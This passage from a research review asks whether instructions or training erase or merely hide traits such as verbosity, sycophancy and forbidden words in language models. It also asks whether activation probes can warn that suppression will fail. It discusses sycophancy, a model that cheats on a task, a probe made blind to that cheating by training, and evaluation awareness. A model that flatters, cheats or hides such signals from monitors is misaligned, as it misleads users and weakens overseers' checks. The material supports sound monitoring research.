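The internal vector for the trait barely changed direction during the character-by-character bans. Its lowest cosine similarity to the original was typically 0.98 in Qwen and 0.99 in Llama. This is unsurprising because the prompt still included the instruction to love the animal, and the bans only affected which tokens the model could choose. The experiment is therefore a clear case of the third possibility, but it doesn't show that instructing the model to suppress the trait would also leave the vector nearly unchanged.

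The result also depended on how the model acquired the trait. When Kim and Choi instilled it by fine-tuning, the training mainly made the first fragment of the animal's name more likely everywhere, and banning that fragment blocked the trait's expression. For prompted traits, intervening inside the model worked better. Replacing the outputs of 16 attention heads with those from a neutral run stopped all four long chains of number bans they tested. With digits banned, it also cut appearances of "raven" from 9.2% to 1.3% of items.

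If verbosity behaves like a prompted trait, banning stock phrases such as "it's worth noting" would only move the padding elsewhere. No one appears to have tested this.

### Suppression by training

Training can stop a model from expressing something by changing either the representation or the way later layers use it. *Hidden, Not Deleted*, by Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), separates the two in a toy network. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. When B is the only feature present, with size m, its output is

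max(0, qm + b)

where q measures how strongly the feature drives its own output and b is a constant. Suppose q = 0.8 and m = 0.5. With b = 0, the output is 0.4. If training lowers b to −1, the sum is −0.6 and the output is 0, although the internal signal is unchanged.

The researchers first froze the part of the network that forms the representation. After suppression, B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it no better than chance (AUROC 0.505). Restoring the old value of b raised the AUROC to 0.815. Because training could not alter the representation, suppression could only hide the feature.

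When training could change the whole network, B's internal representation weakened. The length of its vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring b no longer helped. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken B, because B's signal interfered with theirs. More flexible probes could still detect traces of B. Whether training hides or erases a feature can depend on which parts of the network it can change.

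*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on sycophancy. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. This training made OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected, even though a judge model found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples.

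Removing suspect examples or penalising individual answers worked little better than training the model less, which reduced sycophancy at the cost of what the model was meant to learn. The researchers then penalised the model's *reliance* on a sycophancy direction, v:

penalty = average of ν(h, v)²

ν measures how much the model's preference between two replies depends on the part of the activation h that lies along v. Suppose that preference is 3a + 2s, where a represents accuracy and s represents sycophancy. The penalty pushes the coefficient of s towards zero, but s itself can remain in the activation.

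With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before the preference training, and the model kept nearly all of its gains on other benchmarks. The method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. After training, the original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted probe detected it perfectly. The model still represented sycophancy but relied less on that representation. Pandey similarly found that the attention heads involved in sycophancy persisted after new post-training greatly reduced the behaviour.

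A lower projection onto a fixed direction is weak evidence that a representation has gone, because the representation may have moved to a different direction. If the signal moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2), its projection onto (1, 0) falls from 2 to 0 even though the signal is just as strong. Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model not to cheat on a task. When training could directly adjust the probe's input activations, the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating, but a new probe could still detect it.

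There is no good evidence on whether penalising sycophantic text also lowers its internal projection. A judge that reads only the text doesn't directly penalise activations, so the projection could fall, stay the same or rise. Fel and colleagues' penalty on individual answers doesn't resolve the question, because it did little to control the behaviour. A proper test would use a text penalty that does control the behaviour, and measure projections on the same replies before and after training. If each model were measured on its own replies, the change in wording could explain the result. The test would also need a newly fitted probe, in case the signal had moved.

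Other methods act on the activations during training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model so that its activations on a prompt with misleading additions match those on the clean prompt. The aim is the first possibility, where the additions leave no trace that could affect later tokens. In a preliminary test, the researchers copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, which then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time.

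*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) instead adds a sycophancy direction while the model trains on sycophantic replies. The direction already produces some of the sycophancy, so the model learns less of it in its weights, and removing the direction afterwards can leave the model less sycophantic than ordinary training would. In that study, steering the finished model increased sycophancy more readily than it reduced it.

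### Words and habits

The main gap in this research is that most experiments suppress a word or a concept, not a habit such as verbosity. A forbidden word appears at a particular place in the text and is usually named in the instruction, whereas verbosity is spread over a whole reply and "be brief" doesn't name any phrases to avoid. An instruction to be brief may therefore not leave the traces that come from merely reading a forbidden word, but leakage could be more common because padding takes so many forms. Fel and colleagues did study a habit, but they suppressed it by training, not with an instruction.

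Researchers could adapt Lindsey's copying task to verbosity. They would give a model the same question under three system prompts, one with an instruction to be brief, one with an instruction to write at length and one with no instruction about length. They would then insert the same opening sentence into each reply and measure the projection onto a padding direction at every layer.

If "be brief" prevents the representation from forming, the projection should be low at every layer. If later layers block it, the projection should start about as high as it does without the instruction and then fall. The researchers would look for leakage by letting the model finish each reply and checking whether shorter replies contained more of something else, such as headings, caveats or offers of further help. All of this requires first finding a direction that represents padding and not just length.

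## Whether failed suppression shows before the text does

Suppose an assistant is told to keep its replies under 100 words and usually does. If its activations showed in advance which replies would run over, the software running the model could stop those replies or repeat the instruction. Probes can already predict roughly how long a reply will be from the activations on the prompt. Predicting that an instruction will fail is harder, because the model gets the same instruction every time and usually follows it.

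### What an early signal must do

A useful signal of failing suppression has to meet four requirements:

| Requirement | How a brevity probe could fall short |
|---|---|
| It is available before the first offending token | It works only once the reply is already rambling |
| It predicts failure better than the prompt's text does | It has only learned that requests for essays tend to overrun |
| It works on new prompts | It works on history questions but not on recipes |
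| It separates failing suppression from a tendency that is merely present | It gives a high score whenever the model would ramble without the instruction, even if the instruction works |

The first offending token is easy to locate when the instruction forbids a word or sets a 100-word limit, where it is the start of the 101st word. Padding has no such clear starting point. Software can already count words as they appear, so a probe for length is worth having only if it gives a warning well before the limit.

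To test the second requirement, researchers need a rival predictor that uses only the prompt's text. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made this comparison for a different kind of failure. They trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem. One rival used the length of the question, and another used TF-IDF, which represents a text by the words it contains and gives rarer words more weight. These are some of the AUROC values for mathematics:

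| Model | Linear probe | Words (TF-IDF) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe usually did best, but in the second row it did worse than predictions based only on the length of the question. Without that comparison, the probe's score of 0.68 would look like evidence that the activations contain information that can't be obtained from the prompt.

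The probe also became less accurate as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, perhaps because more of the outcome depended on text the model had not yet written. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may remain in a form that no single direction captures.

Getting probes to work well on new prompts is also hard. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes for harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed predictions based on the prompt's words, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set. In that set, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

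*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses activations from just before a model starts reasoning to predict whether the model will later write a particular marker. One direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median across four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The best of the ten probes compared had a median of 0.661.

The fourth requirement matters because traces of a forbidden concept often remain even when a model successfully avoids it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to represent the concept in order to avoid it. If so, a strong signal could appear whether the model succeeds or fails.

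To separate the strength of a tendency from its resistance to suppression, researchers can compare requests that show the tendency equally strongly without the instruction. For example, two requests might each normally produce 300 words, but when told to stay under 100, the model might write 80 words for the first and 220 for the second. A probe that measures resistance would score the second request higher, while a probe that measures only the tendency would score both the same.

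### Persona vectors before the reply

Anthropic's work on persona vectors tested whether a trait is visible in the model's activations before it replies. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and combined them with various questions. They projected the activation at the last token of each prompt onto the vector for evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), then compared this projection with how strongly the model's reply showed the trait.

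The full paper, by Chen and colleagues, reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.83 between the projection and the later trait score. Squaring these shows that the projection accounts for 56% to 69% of the variation in the scores. The projection also meets the first requirement, because it is measured before the model writes anything.

However, most of the correlation comes from differences between system prompts. The paper reports more modest correlations among replies to the same type of prompt. A made-up example shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of replies under two system prompts, with these averages and standard deviations:

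| System prompt | Projection | Trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages flattery | 1 ± 1 | 20 ± 15 |
| Encourages flattery | 5 ± 1 | 80 ± 15 |

Suppose also that the projection and the score are unrelated among replies to the same prompt. Each group's average projection is 2 from the overall average, and its average score is 30 from the overall average. The correlation across all the replies is then

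r = (2 × 30)/√((2² + 1²)(30² + 15²)) = 60/75 = 0.8

This is within the range that Chen and colleagues found, even though the projection in the example can't predict which replies to a given prompt will be more flattering. Their vectors did better, since some correlation remained within each type of prompt.

An operator who has told a model not to flatter users wants to know which replies will flatter them anyway. These replies all have the same system prompt, so only the weaker correlation is relevant. The stronger one mostly reflects that a model flatters more when told to, which anyone could predict by reading the prompt.

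Later studies have mostly repeated the comparison between prompts. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five system prompts at each of five levels of a trait. Persona vector scores rose roughly in line with the level, although the relationship was weak for hallucination.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, did the same with ten levels of six traits, including sycophancy and empathy. They used Llama-3.1-8B and took the activation at the last token of the user's message. For every trait, a straight-line fit between the projection and the level in the system prompt accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90).

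Karny and colleagues compared the projection with the trait level that the system prompt was meant to produce, so this result doesn't show that the projection predicts the reply. Three people also read 60 of the system prompts and estimated the trait level, and the R² between their estimates and the intended levels was 0.88. This figure and the one for the projection cover different sets of prompts, but they suggest that reading the prompt is about as good a way to estimate the intended level as measuring the activations.

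The same problem affects measurements of drift along the Assistant Axis, where the user's latest message explained most of the variation in the projection.

Another of Anthropic's experiments gives better evidence that activations contain information a reader would miss. It used persona vectors to estimate how much each sample from a large set of real conversations would strengthen a trait if a model trained on it. Training on the samples with the highest estimates strengthened the trait more than training on random samples. This generally held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. For example, some requests for romantic role-play strongly activated the sycophancy vector. But these estimates predict the effect of training, while a monitor would need to predict the next reply.

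### Probes for broken instructions

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would follow an instruction. The probes had AUROC values of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on new types.

The probes therefore did not detect a general signal that the model would fail to follow an instruction. A probe trained on keyword instructions might not usefully predict whether the model will break a word limit. The direction that Heo and colleagues found was also related more to a prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. A predictor that used only the prompt's text might have detected the same differences, but their main results don't include one.

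*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) appears to contradict even the more positive result. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes on nine tasks, such as writing a sentence with a given number of words or writing a positive review. The probes' accuracy stayed near 50% until the reply began, then rose to 85–95%. They conclude that models monitor whether they are following an instruction as they write, with little sign of planning beforehand.

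But their method could hardly have found an early signal. They collected replies from four models and from existing texts, then ran each reply through the model they were studying. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations on a prompt are the same whatever reply follows. If the prompt asks for a four-word sentence, for example, its activations are the same whether the reply is "The sky is blue", which is correct, or "I love music", which isn't. When a prompt has equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies, a probe on the prompt's activations can do no better than chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's own failures are predictable.

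Rocchetti and Ferrara's comparison between tasks doesn't have this problem. Probes trained on one task usually transferred poorly to others, and a probe trained on all nine never reached the peak accuracy of the specialised ones. Heo and colleagues also found that probes failed on new types of instruction.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe for contradictory instructions made the most accurate predictions before the model replied, and it also beat a simple predictor based on the prompt. But the model had to break one of the instructions, so the probe predicted which instruction the model would follow, not whether a habit would override an instruction. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a signal of an actual assistant tendency, giving in to pushback, and found no usable direction in two small models.

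### What a warning is worth when failures are rare

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 replies break a brevity instruction, which is 50 replies. A probe catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. The number of flagged replies is

0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 950 = 40 + 95 = 135

Only 40 of the 135 flagged replies, or about 30%, break the instruction, and the probe misses another 10 that do.

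This probe is better than the ones Heo and colleagues trained. If its scores for the two kinds of reply follow normal distributions with equal spread, it has an AUROC of about 0.93. Under the same assumption, probes with lower AUROC values would give these results at the same false-alarm rate:

| AUROC | Failures caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
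| 0.88 | 32 | 95 | 25% |
| 0.74 | 18 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5 | 95 | 5% |

False alarms may also become more common on new prompts. If the first probe flagged 30% of the obedient replies, close to the lower figure for harmless prompts that sounded harmful, it would flag 325 replies in total, and only 12% of those would break the instruction.

Warnings are more reliable where failures are common. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the model used a forbidden word 44% of the time when that word was by far its most likely answer. At that failure rate, the first probe would flag 408 out of 1,000 replies, and 86% of those flags would be correct.

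The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the operator does after a warning. Repeating the instruction does little harm, so an operator might do it for all 135 replies in the first example. Cutting those replies short would damage 95 that had followed the instruction.

### Recovering from an injected vector

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovers from steering while it writes, which might seem to offer another way to study resistance. When McKenzie and colleagues steered it towards irrelevant subjects, the model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of its replies. About half of these restarts improved the answer, giving the 3.8% successful recovery rate mentioned at the start of this report.

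To find SAE features involved in recovery, the researchers paired each of the model's ordinary answers with either its own question or a different one. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. Switching these features off during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%.

Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce restarts, so the effect was not just a result of disabling 26 active features. The researchers also tested 20 new questions, in case the features mattered only for the questions used to find them. Successful recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but a drop from 12 replies to 9 is too small to be convincing. Restarts of any kind fell more clearly, from 9.6% to 5.9%.

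Two further controls help separate a reaction to the steering from a reaction to the text. In the first, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered replies and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when it answered the same questions with steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text alone can therefore make the model restart, and steering mainly makes recovery harder.

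The second control tested why the model stays on topic after a restart even though the steering continues. The researchers scored how relevant the text was in three conditions, all with steering:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No earlier on-topic text | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage from an unsteered reply | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction, from an internal mechanism that opposes the steering, or from both.

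The activity of the 26 features began to change before the words of the correction but after the model had written the off-topic text, so it doesn't give early warning of failed suppression. The features were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in replies that were correct from the start, but this may only show that they respond to off-topic text. To predict recovery, their activity would have to differ between off-topic replies that later restart and the much larger number that don't.

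Resisting an injected vector also differs from resisting an instruction. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the vector pushed the model away from the user's question and recovery brought it back, whereas a model that stays verbose despite "be brief" is not doing what the user asked. A model that recovers well from steering might therefore be better at following instructions. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

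The vector also enters the activations directly and stays the same at every token, whereas an instruction affects them only through the model's processing of the prompt. The researchers mostly excluded features with abstract labels, such as conversational style, because models have difficulty recognising that kind of steering as abnormal. This probably excluded features for hedging or wordiness, so we know little about whether a model would recover from steering towards or away from them.

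### Resistance or a strong tendency

*Semantic Gravity Wells* comes closest to measuring failed suppression separately from the tendency. For each of 2,500 questions, it measures the probability that Qwen2.5-7B will give the obvious one-word answer, first without a prohibition (P₀) and then when the prompt forbids that answer (P₁). P₀ measures the strength of the tendency, and P₀ − P₁ measures how much the instruction suppresses it.

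The strength of the tendency, P₀, predicts failure on average. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when P₀ was at least 0.8. But individual questions varied widely, and the model often followed the instruction even when the tendency was strong.

Among questions with P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability of the forbidden word by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and 0.19 when it didn't. Without the instruction, the two groups were almost indistinguishable, with final probabilities of 0.93 and 0.94 for the word's first token. With the instruction, they diverged only in the last few layers. This comparison meets the fourth requirement because the tendency is about equally strong in both groups and only the suppression differs.

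The size of the gap depends partly on the definition of failure. A case counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, which usually requires a high P₁. The study also doesn't test whether the late-layer difference can predict failures on new questions.

The difference provides very little warning because it appears in the last six layers of the same computation that produces the forbidden word. A monitor could still block the word at that point, but so could software that checks each word before showing it.

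The model's attention heads attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern did not signal that suppression would fail.

No study appears to have detected, before the model starts to write, that an assistant tendency will resist suppression. Chen and colleagues predicted how strongly a trait would appear, but mostly from differences between prompts that encouraged it and prompts that discouraged it. Heo and colleagues predicted before the reply whether the model would break an instruction, but did not separate resistance to suppression from the strength of the underlying habit. *Semantic Gravity Wells* separates the two, but only for single words and only as the model chooses them. To test this for verbosity, researchers would need to compare requests that get equally long replies when the model isn't asked to be brief, then check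 whether activations at the end of the prompt predict which replies will ignore a request to be brief.
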